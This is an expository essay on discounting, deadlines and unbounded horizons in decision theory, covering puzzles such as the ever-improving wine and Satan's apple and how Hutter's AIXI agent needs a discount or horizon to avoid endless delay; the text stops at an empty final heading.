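# Time Limits and the Incentive to Act Efficiently: Discounting, Deadlines and Unbounded Horizons

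## Time budgets, discounting and what it means to act efficiently

Intertemporal choice is the part of economics and decision theory that deals with decisions whose costs and benefits fall at different times. Examples include saving for retirement, felling a forest, ending a job search and programming a machine to plan ahead. Most accounts of such decisions assume some time pressure, because the person will die, the offer will lapse, or the person cares less about next year than about today. Without that pressure, an agent (a person, firm, animal or program that makes choices) may lose nothing by waiting, and it is harder to explain why it should hurry or economise.

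Hurrying and economising are different, although people call both "efficient". Suppose a woman wants to paint her garden fence. Painting it this weekend instead of in the autumn is speed. Using two tins of paint and one afternoon, where a careless painter would need four tins and a whole weekend, is economy. Sanding the wood first and waiting for a dry week, so that the paint lasts ten years, is quality. If guests arrive on Saturday, she may hire a helper and skip the sanding, so she finishes sooner but pays more and gets a worse fence. If no guests are coming, she can wait for the dry week, but a tin costs the same in June as in September, so having more time doesn't determine how many she should use.

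### Horizons, budgets and the discount factor

An agent's horizon is the period of future time whose outcomes it takes into account, which may be finite or unbounded. A time budget is a fixed amount of time within which the agent must act, after which it can gain nothing more. A student in a three-hour exam has a time budget of three hours, but her horizon extends beyond her degree.

A time budget gives an agent little guidance about when to act within it. For an agent that lives 100 steps and wants the largest total reward, ten points at step 3 and ten points at step 97 are worth the same. Hutter (2006) stresses this indifference in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*. With no last step, one point per step and two points per step both add up to infinity, so the agent cannot use the total to prefer the second. Some theorists turn to average reward, the long-run reward per unit of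 time, but a discount factor is the more common remedy.

The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight is multiplied for each step of delay. An agent that expects rewards r₀ now, r₁ one step later and so on tries to maximise the discounted sum

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.95, a reward of 100 points ten steps away counts as about 60 points today, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Discounting also gives an endless stream of one point per step a finite value, 1/(1 − γ) = 20, and a stream of two points per step a value of 40, so the agent can rank them. At γ = 1 there is no discounting. The discount rate, −ln γ, expresses the same shrinkage as a continuous rate per step, about 5.1% when γ is 0.95.

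On paper an agent of this kind looks ahead for ever. In practice its attention runs out, and Hutter measures where. The rewards from h steps ahead onwards carry a share γʰ of the total weight. The effective horizon is the delay at which that share has fallen to a half. Setting γʰ = 1/2 and solving gives

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ),

or about 13.5 steps at γ = 0.95, 69 steps at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. The choice of one half is only a convention. In the more general definition of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the theorist picks the share to ignore, and an agent with γ = 0.95 has to look 59 steps ahead to take in all but 5% of the weight. Whatever the cut-off, some tasks lie beyond it. Hutter notes that an effective horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses and hopeless for chess.

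### Why a risk of loss works like a discount

A discount factor can represent risk as well as impatience. If an agent has no impatience but each step carries a 5% chance that the reward vanishes before anyone collects it, the reward survives ten steps with probability 0.95¹⁰. A promise of 100 points then has an expected value of about 60, the same figure as before. Economists and biologists call the chance of loss per unit of time a hazard. In continuous time, a reward under a constant hazard λ survives to time t with probability e^(−λt), and matching this to γᵗ gives γ = e^(−λ), as in the derivation in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019). The calculation is the same if the agent may die instead of the reward vanishing. In *General Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) interpret γ as describing an agent that dies with probability 1 − γ at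 each step and cares about nothing afterwards.

The match is exact only when the agent knows the hazard. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or 9% per step, the average chance of surviving the first step is still 95%, but the average chance of surviving fifty steps is about 31%, compared with under 8% for a known 5% hazard. Nearly all the rewards that last that long face the low hazard, so the appropriate discount rate falls as the delay grows. Averaging over possible hazards in this way can produce hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on a reward drops steeply at first and then flattens out.

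### The waiting rule

A discount factor makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, but waiting may also bring benefits. Wine matures, savings earn interest, and a surveyor learns more about the ground. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) sets out one rule for such cases across biology, economics and machine learning. The agent wants to maximise the reward available at a given time multiplied by its discount weight. Waiting raises the reward and lowers the weight, so the product rises as long as the reward's percentage growth rate exceeds the discount rate. The agent should therefore wait until the two rates are equal, and then act.

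In the worked example, a reward grows by one unit per unit of time, and the discount rate is 5%. At time t the reward's growth rate is 1/t, which falls over time because each one-unit increase is a smaller percentage of what has already built up.

| Time of collection | Reward | Growth rate at that time | Value seen from time 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 6.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 5% | 7.4 |
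| 30 | 30 | 3.3% | 6.7 |
| 40 | 40 | 2.5% | 5.4 |

The best time to collect is 20, when 1/t has fallen to 5%. An agent that first meets the reward at time 25 should collect it at once. The best time is always one divided by the discount rate, so a more patient agent ends up with more by waiting longer, until time 40 at a rate of 2.5% or time 100 at a rate of 1%.

There may be no best moment to collect a reward that grows over time. If the reward grows by a constant percentage that is higher than the discount rate, waiting is always better, so the agent never collects. If the percentage is lower, the agent collects immediately.

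Discounting encourages an agent to take gains early and put off costs. If an agent has a 5% annual discount rate and a debt that grows by 3% a year, the present value of the payment falls the longer the agent waits, so it never pays. Tannira and Bettencourt call this seemingly rational and ruinous. Discounting can also delay useful actions, because many of them begin with a cost.

Finding things out is one of them. Suppose one slot machine gives half a point on every pull. Another has a 10% chance of being a good machine that always gives a full point; otherwise it always gives nothing, and a single pull reveals which. Trying it loses 0.4 points on average, since the agent gives up half a point for an expected tenth. In return, the agent has a 10% chance of gaining an extra half point on every later pull, worth an average of 0.05 points per pull. Tannira and Bettencourt treat the trial as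 an investment, and here its return is about 11.8% per step. An agent with γ = 0.95, whose discount rate is 5.1%, should try the machine. An agent with γ = 0.8, whose rate is 22.3%, should not. It avoids the initial loss but will keep using the half-point machine forever, even if the other one is better.

### Where discounting comes from

Tannira and Bettencourt trace discounting to three origins. The first is pure impatience, a preference for getting things sooner simply because it is sooner. The second is hazard, the risk that a later reward is never received. The third is a changing standard of value, as when prices rise or people grow richer and an extra pound matters less to them.

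All three went into the discount rate that the British government used for years. Officials who appraise public projects follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), and until 2026 they discounted most benefits in the first thirty years at 3.5% a year after inflation. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) break this rate down into 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for the risk of catastrophe and 2% for expected growth in consumption. At 3.5%, a benefit of £100 thirty years away counts as £36. With pure time preference alone it would count as £86, so most of the discount reflected risk and expected growth rather than impatience. Freeman and Groom recommended a rate of 3%, made up of a 2% risk-free rate and 1% for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. The government has since lowered its headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026).

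Hazard explains individual behavior less well. Tannira and Bettencourt cite findings that mortality alone would justify discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in people and animals. Other hazards and slowing rewards can explain part of the difference.

Poor foresight may also explain some discounting. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) model people who are perfectly patient but whose estimates of future benefits and harms get noisier with distance. The noisier the estimate, the more a sensible person relies on what such things are usually like, so large benefits and harms look more ordinary the further off they are. When the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, and the usual value is near zero, these people on average choose as if they gave the future a weight of 1/(1 + αt), where α is the ratio of the noise variance at a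 delay of one step to the variance of the true values. With α = 0.1, something ten steps away gets half its true weight.

In their example, a driver spots a distant pothole. Steering round it would mean a loss of 2 units, and hitting it will mean a loss of 4. But most potholes cause a loss of about 1, and at that distance her own impression should get a weight of only one tenth. Her estimate of the damage is therefore 1 + 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 1.3 on average. She drives straight on and loses 4, although she cares about the damage as much as she would if it were happening now.

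Gabaix and Laibson cite monkeys that discounted by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but hardly discounted at all when the experimenters recast the choice as foraging. This suggests that much of the apparent impatience was confusion. Gabaix and Laibson also acknowledge an odd implication of their model, that a mildly pleasant event can look better from far away than from close up if events of its kind are usually very pleasant. The model also allows for real impatience alongside the noise. The remedy depends on the cause. Better information would make the driver act sooner, whereas someone who faces a real hazard needs protection from it, and a purely impatient person has made no mistake that information could correct.

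### Keeping to a plan

An agent is time-consistent if, when nothing unexpected has happened, its later self still wants to carry out its earlier self's plan. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955) shows that if the weight of a reward depends only on how far off it is, time-consistency requires a constant discount factor, though that factor can be very impatient. Suppose someone decides in 1956 how to divide her spending between 1957 and 1958. She will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative weight of the two years has stayed the same. Those years are one and two years away in 1956, but zero and one year away in 1957, so the weight must fall by the same proportion over the first year of delay as over the second. The same argument applies to every later year. Hyperbolic weights are therefore not time-consistent. A person who gives a reward t weeks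 away the weight 1/(1 + t) prefers $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years. After three years she takes the $20, because $50 in three weeks is worth only $12.50 to her. Present bias, which is extra weight on whatever happens now, causes similar reversals. Strotz thought a person who knows this about herself could sensibly either bind her future self in advance or choose the best plan among those she will actually follow.

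Patient people with noisy foresight also reverse their choices, but Gabaix and Laibson observe that such people don't want to bind themselves to the earlier choice, because their later self can judge the options more accurately.

Strotz's result concerns weights that depend on delay. Lattimore and Hutter show that if weights are attached to calendar dates instead, any pattern of weights is consistent. A fixed time budget is therefore consistent, since its last day does not change. So is a scheme in which the agent's effective horizon equals its age, which Hutter thinks is roughly how people plan their lives. A window that moves along with the agent is not consistent. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can at each step either stop and take a reward or move on. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, then 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. An agent that counts only the present step and the next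 one plans to move on once and take 2/3. One step later it can see 3/4, so it moves on again, and it keeps doing this forever and collects nothing. An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.95 moves on three times, takes 4/5 and stops.

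## A wine that improves for ever: when waiting is always better

Under the waiting rule, an agent collects a reward once its growth has slowed to the discount rate. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a reward that never reaches that point, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*. Ordinary fine wine improves for some years and then goes bad, but his EverBetter Wine keeps improving for ever. When should its owner drink it?

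Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, imagines that the bottle belongs to someone who will never die. However long she has already waited, she would be better off, all things considered, waiting one more day, because the improvement in the wine outweighs any thirst, boredom or shortage of cellar space. So every evening she has a good reason to leave the bottle until tomorrow. But if she acts on that reason every evening, she never drinks the wine, and she would have done better to open it on the first night.

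### Why no day is best

Suppose the wine gives her v(t) points if she drinks it on day t, and nothing if she never drinks it. The value v(t) starts above zero and increases every day. Under any definite plan, she either drinks on some day n or never drinks. Drinking on day n is not the best plan, because drinking on day n + 1 gives her more. Never drinking is not the best plan either, because drinking today gives her more than nothing. So no definite plan is best.

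The proof uses only the order of the values, so the same problem arises when the value is bounded. For example, instead of the wine, she could have a button that she can press only once and that earns her 1 − (1/2)ᵗ points if she presses it at time t. She would earn 0.5 points at time 1, 0.75 at time 2, 0.875 at time 3 and about 0.999 at time 10, but never a full point. Waiting one more step always earns more, so there is no best time to press the button, as with the wine.

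A ceiling on the payoff limits how much she can lose by choosing arbitrarily. If she presses the button at time 10, she gives up less than a thousandth of a point compared with any later press. If a wine gains a point a day and she drinks it on day 10, there is no limit to what she gives up. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, make this point with an example in which God offers to let you live for any finite time you choose. If the value of extra years levels off, "pick a large number" is vague but useful advice, but if every year adds the same amount, no number counts as large. They would then stop asking which choice is rational and only rank the choices, with two years better than one and three better than two.

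*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) turns the vague advice into a rule. When no option is best, the agent may take any option within some tiny distance of the ceiling or, if there is no ceiling, any option worth more than some huge amount. With a tolerance of a thousandth of a point, she may press the button at time 10 or later. Meacham adopts the rule for convenience, and neither the wine example nor the button example determines how small the tolerance or how huge the amount should be.

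### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline solves the problem by giving the owner a best date. If she has 1,000 days to drink the wine, each day is better than the one before, so her best choice is to drink it on day 1,000. The deadline gives her no reason to drink any earlier.

A deadline gives her a best time to drink only if it is a fixed date and includes a last permitted moment. If the deadline moves back as time passes, she never reaches it. Suppose instead that she may drink at any instant before midnight but not at midnight itself, and the wine improves continuously. Whichever instant she picks, there is a later one before midnight when the wine is better, so she again has no best time. The puzzle can therefore arise within a single evening, since it requires an endless supply of later options, and unlimited time is just the most familiar way to get one.

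Discounting can also end the wait, but only for some wines. Suppose a wine is worth one point on day 1, two points on day 2 and so on, like the reward in the worked example of the waiting rule. An owner with γ = 0.95 does best to drink it on day 19 or 20, and an owner with γ = 0.999 does best to wait until day 999 or 1,000.

If a wine doubles in value every day, each day's wait multiplies its value by 2 and its discount weight by 0.95, so its discounted value rises by 90% a day forever.

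| Day | Wine that gains a point a day, discounted at γ = 0.95 | Wine that doubles daily, discounted at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 613 |
| 20 | 7.2 | about 376,000 |
| 50 | 3.8 | about 87 trillion |

Only an owner with γ below one half would drink the doubling wine, and she would drink it immediately. With γ at exactly one half, every day is equally good. The button, however, has a best time to press under any constant discount factor below 1, because its payoff never exceeds one point and discounting eventually shrinks it faster than waiting improves it. At γ = 0.95 the best time is 4, and at γ = 0.999 it is 9.

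Discounting helps less with Pollock's puzzle than it seems to, because the puzzle assumes that the owner is better off waiting even after her impatience is counted. If she has γ = 0.95 and her bottle gains a point a day, it isn't an EverBetter Wine, because waiting past day 20 lowers its discounted value. If the bottle's value doubles every day, it is an EverBetter Wine, and discounting gives her no reason to stop waiting.

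### Settling for a good enough bottle

Perhaps she should give up on the best day and accept a good one. The economist Herbert Simon popularized the term "satisficing" for ending a search at the first option one considers good enough. The philosopher Michael Slote imagines a man who has to sell his house and accepts the first satisfactory offer, although he could wait a few days for a higher one at no cost or risk. Slote thinks this can be rational, because the man may be modest in what he wants.

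Schmidtz doubts it. In real housing markets, people who turn down a good offer run a risk, and that may be why the seller's choice looks sensible. So suppose he receives two offers at once, of $200,000 and $210,000, and would prefer the larger sum. Both are satisfactory, so the fact that the lower offer is satisfactory can't be a reason to choose it over the higher one. The owner of the wine is in much the same position. She knows that tomorrow's wine will be better and that she can have it, so she isn't searching for a better bottle that may not exist, and if today's wine is good enough then tomorrow's is too.

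Schmidtz does defend satisficing where stopping saves something. Someone who buys the first decent toothpaste saves time for things that matter more to her, and working out the best moment to stop comparing would waste time too. *We Are Optimizers* distinguishes this instrumental satisficing from the genuine kind, in which a person would stop even if the time saved had no other use.

An instrumental reason can set a threshold for when to act. Suppose that watching the button loses her a thousandth of a point per step. Waiting from time 8 to time 9 gains almost two thousandths, so it is worthwhile. Waiting from time 9 to time 10 gains slightly less than one thousandth, so she should press at time 9. The same loss would never justify drinking a wine that gains a whole point every day. And if the wine's improvement always outweighs the trouble of waiting, as Pollock stipulates, she can't justify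 drinking it by the trouble she would save.

A threshold without such a reason conflicts with some modest-looking rules of choice. Rubio (2017), in *God Meets Satan's Apple*, uses two of them in an argument about which world a god should create. One forbids taking the worst available option when there are others. The other holds that an acceptable option remains acceptable after some of its rivals disappear. Together they leave the owner of the wine with nothing she may do:

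1. Never drinking is her worst option, so she may not choose it.
2. Remove it from the list. The worst option left is drinking on day 1, so on the shorter list day 1 is unacceptable. It must then have been unacceptable on the full list too, or else the removal would have changed its status.
3. Remove day 1 as well, and the same reasoning rules out day 2, then day 3, and every other day.

A satisficer can avoid this problem by rejecting the ban on worst options. If she regards 100 points as enough, a bottle worth 100 is acceptable even when every alternative is better. That seems reasonable if the alternatives are hard to obtain, but here she can obtain them by doing nothing, so she again faces Schmidtz's question about the two offers.

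Schmidtz answers by separating the reason for choosing some date from the reason for choosing a particular one. The owner might resolve to drink the wine within the year and then pick New Year's Eve as the obvious occasion. She can defend having picked a date, even though she can't defend choosing New Year's Eve over the following day, because her only alternative was to stay undecided for ever. This is a sound reason to settle on a date, but a date a year later would end her indecision equally well and give her a better wine. And when New Year's Eve comes, she will have the same reason to put off drinking it as on any other evening.

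### Leaving the date to chance

She could use a random device that signals her to drink with probability p each day from day 1 onwards. If p is above zero, the chance that she waits for ever is zero, and on average she drinks on day 1/p. The wine that gains a point a day then gives her an average of 100 points if p is 1% and 1,000 points if p is 0.1%. For the button, the average payoff is 1/(1 + p), or about 0.990 and 0.999 for the same values of p. Her average payoff rises as p gets smaller, but if p is zero she waits for ever and gets nothing.

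No other random rule is best either. Any rule that gives her some chance of drinking can be improved by making her wait one day longer after the signal. She then drinks a better bottle whenever she would have drunk under the old rule, and nothing changes otherwise.

Even an infinite average doesn't protect a rule from this improvement. Suppose she tosses a fair coin on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and drinks the first time it lands heads. With the wine that gains a point a day, her average payoff is

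2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no limit, although half the time she drinks on day 2 and gets only two points. Adding a day to the rule would still give her a better bottle every time. Comparing averages would not reveal the improvement, because both averages are infinite.

A random device also works only if she follows its signal. When the signal comes, tomorrow's wine is still better than tonight's, and she can ignore it as easily as she can ignore a fixed date like New Year's Eve.

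### Satan's apple

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne examine what happens when people can't make their later selves keep to a plan. In their puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may take any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden of Eden.

In Meacham's numerical version, the first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and Eve gets points equal to the size of each piece she takes. Expulsion gives her −10 points. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, so he has offered them all by the end of the second minute. If Eve takes the first t pieces and stops, she gets 1 − (1/2)ᵗ points, the same as the button gives. If she takes every piece, she gets the whole apple but is expelled, for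 a total of −9 points.

Satan argues that Eve does better to take the first piece, whatever she does about the others. If she is going to take only finitely many of the others, the first gives her more apple without a penalty. If she is going to take infinitely many, God will expel her anyway, so she may as well have the extra half an apple. The same argument works for every piece, and if Eve follows it each time, she takes infinitely many pieces and is expelled.

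If Eve makes all her choices at once, the argument fails. Arntzenius and colleagues compare her with someone dressing for a party, whose green trousers look better than her other trousers whatever else she wears. If this person has finitely many outfits, one of them must be at least as good as all the rest. It has to include the green trousers, because otherwise she could improve it by changing trousers. But Eve has infinitely many selections of pieces to choose from, and none of them is best. So although each piece would improve any selection that lacks it, she isn't obliged to take them all.

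If Eve has to choose one piece at a time, how she fares depends on how much control she has over her later choices. If she can irrevocably commit herself at the start to taking only the first million pieces, she stays in Eden with almost the whole apple. If she can't commit herself, and is sure that taking or refusing this piece won't affect what she does later, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rationality requires her to take every piece, even though she loses Eden. They ask the reader to imagine a separate adviser for each piece, all with Eve's interests at heart and none able to influence the others. Every adviser should recommend taking the piece. Agents like Eve who can't commit themselves suffer, in the paper's words, "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

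The commitment must be extremely reliable. Suppose Eve resolves to refuse all further pieces, but each time has an independent one in ten million chance of taking the piece anyway. With infinitely many pieces to come, she is practically certain to take infinitely many. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed this out to Arntzenius and his co-authors. The same weakness would help the owner of the wine. If she had a one in ten million chance each day of opening the bottle by accident, she would be practically certain to drink it eventually, after ten million days on average.

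Meacham agrees that binding would save Eve but denies that this excuses a theory that leads her to disaster without it. If Eve can bind herself, she has extra options and so faces a different decision problem. A theory's success in that problem doesn't justify what it recommends when she lacks those options. The excuse would work only if no theory could save Eve without them, and Meacham constructs one that can. In cohesive decision theory, the agent evaluates whole strategies by its initial beliefs and values, then does at each moment what the best strategy prescribes. When no strategy is best, as with the apple, the theory can use Meacham's tolerance. Eve may then stop after 100 pieces because that is her strategy, without any device to hold her to it. Other theories, by Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, go further and require her to stop where she planned to.

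The objection is a good one, but cohesive decision theory also has an awkward result. An alcoholic might enjoy the atmosphere of her local bar but expect to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go. Under standard decision theory, which takes her expected lapse into account, she should stay at home. Following the best overall plan is safe only for people who will carry it out, and binding is needed because some people won't.

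Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, identify a common feature of such puzzles, which they call discontinuity at infinity. Each plan in a series is better than the last, but the plan that the series approaches is far worse than any of the later ones. For the button, the plans are to press at time 1, time 2, time 3 and so on. Their payoffs approach one point, but the plans themselves approach never pressing, which yields nothing. Eve's payoffs also approach one point as she takes more pieces, but taking every piece gives her −9.

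This challenges the money-pump argument, which holds that circular preferences are irrational because they can be exploited. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge her a small fee for each exchange until she runs out of money. But a trader could also exploit the owner of the button. Waiting from time t to time t + 1 adds (1/2)ᵗ⁺¹ to its payoff, so the trader could charge her half that gain for each extension. If she starts at time 1 and always pays, she loses a quarter of a point in total and never presses the button. Yet she simply prefers more points to fewer, which isn't a circular preference. Bartha and colleagues conclude that if the proposed solutions to their puzzles fail, money-pump arguments are invalid, because people with sensible preferences can also be exploited.

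They consider whether Eve's deliberation could settle where she stops. In their model, she raises or lowers the probability of taking each piece as she works out which choice looks better. Her probabilities can stop changing only when, for each piece, the probability that she takes it after taking all the earlier ones is either 0 or 1. That holds whether she stops after ten pieces, stops after a million or takes the whole apple, so this condition doesn't determine where she should stop.

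### Whether binding helps with the wine

Taking a piece is better for Eve whatever she does afterwards, but waiting is better for the owner of the wine only if she eventually drinks it. If she expects to wait for ever, she should drink it now.

An owner who can't bind herself therefore has no forecast of her own choices that she could believe while also making the best choice every day. Suppose she predicts that she will drink on day 500. Drinking that day is her best choice only if she would never drink on any later day. But if she reached day 501 expecting never to drink afterwards, she should drink then, and she would get a better bottle. So she should wait on day 500. The same reasoning rules out every other date. She also can't predict that she will never drink, because then she should drink today.

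Rubio notices another difference. If Satan didn't speed up his offers, Eve could accept pieces for ever at a steady pace and never have eaten infinitely many. A steady pace doesn't help in another puzzle from Bartha and colleagues, in which a dead man earns one day in heaven for each mark he makes in a notebook but has to make the marks in hell. If he keeps adding marks, he spends eternity in hell. The wine is similar, since its owner gets no benefit until she stops waiting.

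Binding herself lets her avoid an endless wait. She could sign a contract that obliges a friend to open the bottle on day 1,000, whatever she says at the time. If the wine gains a point a day, she gets 1,000 points. But she still has to choose the date, and she could just as easily choose day 1,001. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that even an Eve who can bind herself has no best plan, and they compare the difficulty to that of a hungry donkey between two equally good bales of hay, which will go to one of them rather than starve. The donkey loses nothing by choosing either bale, but whichever date the wine's owner picks, the next day would have given her a better bottle.

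## Hutter's immortal agent: a machine that maximises reward without an end date

The designer of a reward-maximising machine has to write its horizon into the program, so the trouble with the wine can also arise as a design fault. The best-known case is AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each cycle AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It doesn't know the rules of its environment, so it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so one that is ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much. AIXI then takes the action with the highest weighted average of future reward. No computer can do this calculation exactly, and *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as a formal definition rather than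 an algorithm. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that the definition also requires a time horizon or a discounting scheme. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter calls the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model.

### "Immortal agents are lazy"

The simplest choice is to give the agent a finite lifetime. If it will run for m cycles, it should maximise its total reward up to cycle m. But people rarely know m in advance, partly because they run a machine for longer when its output is good. Hutter therefore considered letting m grow without limit. In each cycle, the agent would take whichever action is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes.

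Hutter shows what can go wrong using an agent with two actions, a and b. Action a earns nothing. Action b earns a reward only the first time the agent takes it, and that reward is (k − 1)/k in cycle k, which is 0 in cycle 1, 0.5 in cycle 2 and 0.99 in cycle 100. An agent with a lifetime of m cycles should therefore take a until cycle m, then take b. This means that in any cycle k, the best action is a for every lifetime longer than k, and it remains a as m grows without bound. An agent that follows this limit takes a in every cycle and earns nothing, although it could have earned a reward as close to 1 as it liked by waiting long enough before taking b.

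This problem has no best plan, just as there is no best time to press the button whose reward grows the longer its owner waits. Taking the limit still produces a plan, but it is the worst one available. Hutter sums this up as "immortal agents are lazy".

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) contains Hutter's original example. For every √l consecutive days of work, an agent can take l days of holiday, so two days of work earn four days off and ten days earn a hundred. The agent receives one point of reward for each day of holiday and none for work. An agent with 110 days to live does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and rest for 10,000. If it instead keeps alternating two days of work with four of rest, it collects points on only two thirds of its days. The opening stretch of work grows with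 the agent's lifetime, and an immortal agent works forever without a day off.

Using average reward helps only partly. In the example with actions a and b, every plan has a long-run average of zero, because a single reward averaged over endless time is zero. In the holiday example, the agent could work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. Its average would then approach one point a day. But Hutter points out that no finite number of cycles affects an infinite average. The agent could waste its first million days, then follow the same schedule and get the same average.

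### How discounting sets a date

With a discount factor γ, taking b in cycle k is worth γᵏ(k − 1)/k. Waiting one more cycle multiplies the weight by γ and raises the reward to k/(k + 1). The agent should therefore wait as long as

γ × k/(k + 1) > (k − 1)/k.

Multiplying both sides by (k + 1)/k turns this into γ > 1 − 1/k², and rearranging gives

k < 1/√(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 10. In cycle 9 the agent still prefers to wait, and in cycle 10 it is indifferent between acting at once and acting in cycle 11.

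| γ | Best cycle for action b | Reward | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.80 | 13.5 cycles |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 0.90 or 0.91 | 69 cycles |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 0.99 | 6,931 cycles |

The square root appears because waiting one more cycle increases the reward by a fraction of about 1/k², while discounting reduces it by a fraction of 1 − γ. To make the agent wait ten times as long, a designer has to make 1 − γ a hundred times smaller.

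This works only for a fixed γ. As γ approaches 1, the best cycle for taking b gets later without bound, and an agent that followed the limiting policy would again never take b. The designer therefore has to choose a value of γ, which sets a time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) cycles. Hutter objects that every discount of this kind introduces such a time scale, and that the general problem of intelligence gives no basis for choosing it.

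A real danger might determine the discount rate, but an agent that learns would revise that rate. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that AIXI becomes increasingly certain that it will not die, given the actions it actually takes. If AIXI set its discount rate by its own estimate of the danger, the rate would fall towards zero as it aged.

A designer could also leave out discounting and restrict the tasks instead. Lattimore and Hutter allow this if the most an agent can still gain after cycle t shrinks to zero as t grows. The agent then has a reason to hurry because the rewards themselves shrink over time. Hutter's example violates this condition because the agent can still gain almost a full point no matter how long it waits.

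### A horizon that moves with the agent

A designer might have an immortal agent look a fixed number of cycles ahead, as chess programs commonly look a fixed number of moves ahead. With a two-cycle window and no discounting, the agent never takes action b, because in every cycle it plans to take it in the next one. It puts off the growing reward in Lattimore and Hutter's example for the same reason.

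An agent that foresees this can do better. Lattimore and Hutter treat its successive selves as players in a game, each of whom chooses one action. In their example, the rewards for stopping are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and each self looks two steps ahead. A self should wait if the next self will stop, because the next reward is larger. If the next self will wait, the current self should stop, because otherwise it gets no reward within its window. Stopping and waiting must therefore alternate. Either the odd-numbered selves would stop and the agent earns 1/2, or the even-numbered selves would stop and it earns 2/3. The agent no longer delays for ever, but it never reaches the larger, later rewards. Lattimore and Hutter count the lack of a single answer as another reason to choose a time-consistent discount.

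A short window does much less harm when the agent also discounts within it. With γ = 0.95, even an agent with a two-cycle window takes b in cycle 5, exactly as it would without a window, because from then on waiting one more cycle loses more than it gains. Lattimore and Hutter prove more generally that if an agent with a time-consistent discount looks only N steps ahead, its later changes of plan reduce its discounted reward by at most the combined weight of steps N to 2N − 2. For γ = 0.95 and N = 200, that is about 0.0007 points, out of a possible discounted total of 19 for an agent that can earn one point per step. They add that fixed windows rarely seem to cause game-playing programs serious trouble, presumably because few games reward delay in the way this example does.

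### Farsightedness that grows with age

An agent stays time-consistent as long as the weight it gives a reward depends only on the reward's calendar date, so a designer can choose almost any pattern of weights. Hutter compares several of these patterns by effective horizon.

| Weight on cycle k | Effective horizon | In cycle 10 | In cycle 100 | In cycle 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to cycle 1,000, then 0 | half the time left | 496 | 451 | 1 |
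| 0.99ᵏ | constant | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| 1/(k(k + 1)) | k | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 1/k^1.5 | about 3k | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1/(k ln² k) | about k² | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

An agent with a fixed lifetime becomes more short-sighted as the end approaches, and an agent with a geometric discount always looks equally far ahead. Under power discounting, where the weight is k raised to a fixed power below −1, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. The weight 1/(k(k + 1)) behaves in much the same way. Hutter likes a growing horizon because the designer doesn't have to choose a lifetime or a γ that suits every task. It also helps an agent learn, since one with a fixed γ may stick with an inferior option for ever, like the agent that never tried the second slot machine.

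However, a growing horizon doesn't make the agent patient in Hutter's own example. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), half a point in cycle 2 is worth 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12, and two thirds of a point in cycle 3 is worth 1/12 × 2/3 = 1/18. The agent therefore takes b in cycle 2 and earns 0.5, where an agent with γ = 0.95 earns 0.8. An older agent that first met the choice in cycle 100 would also act immediately, because its weights would fall by about 2% in the next cycle and waiting that long would improve the reward by about 0.01%. A long effective horizon gives the distant future as a whole a lot of weight, but the agent may still refuse to wait one cycle for a slightly better reward.

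In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter favours a still more farsighted scheme, which gives cycle k the weight 2 to the power of −K(k), where K(k) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number k. The effective horizon then grows faster than any computable function. A designer who wanted more short-sighted behaviour could still get it by making the rewards themselves shrink over time. Hutter was unsure how much the choice of horizon matters. He thought any enormous lifetime with a simple description might be enough, such as 2 to the power of 2¹⁶ cycles, but that the horizon might also turn out to be a central problem for any AI system that plans.

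### Acting well in the long run

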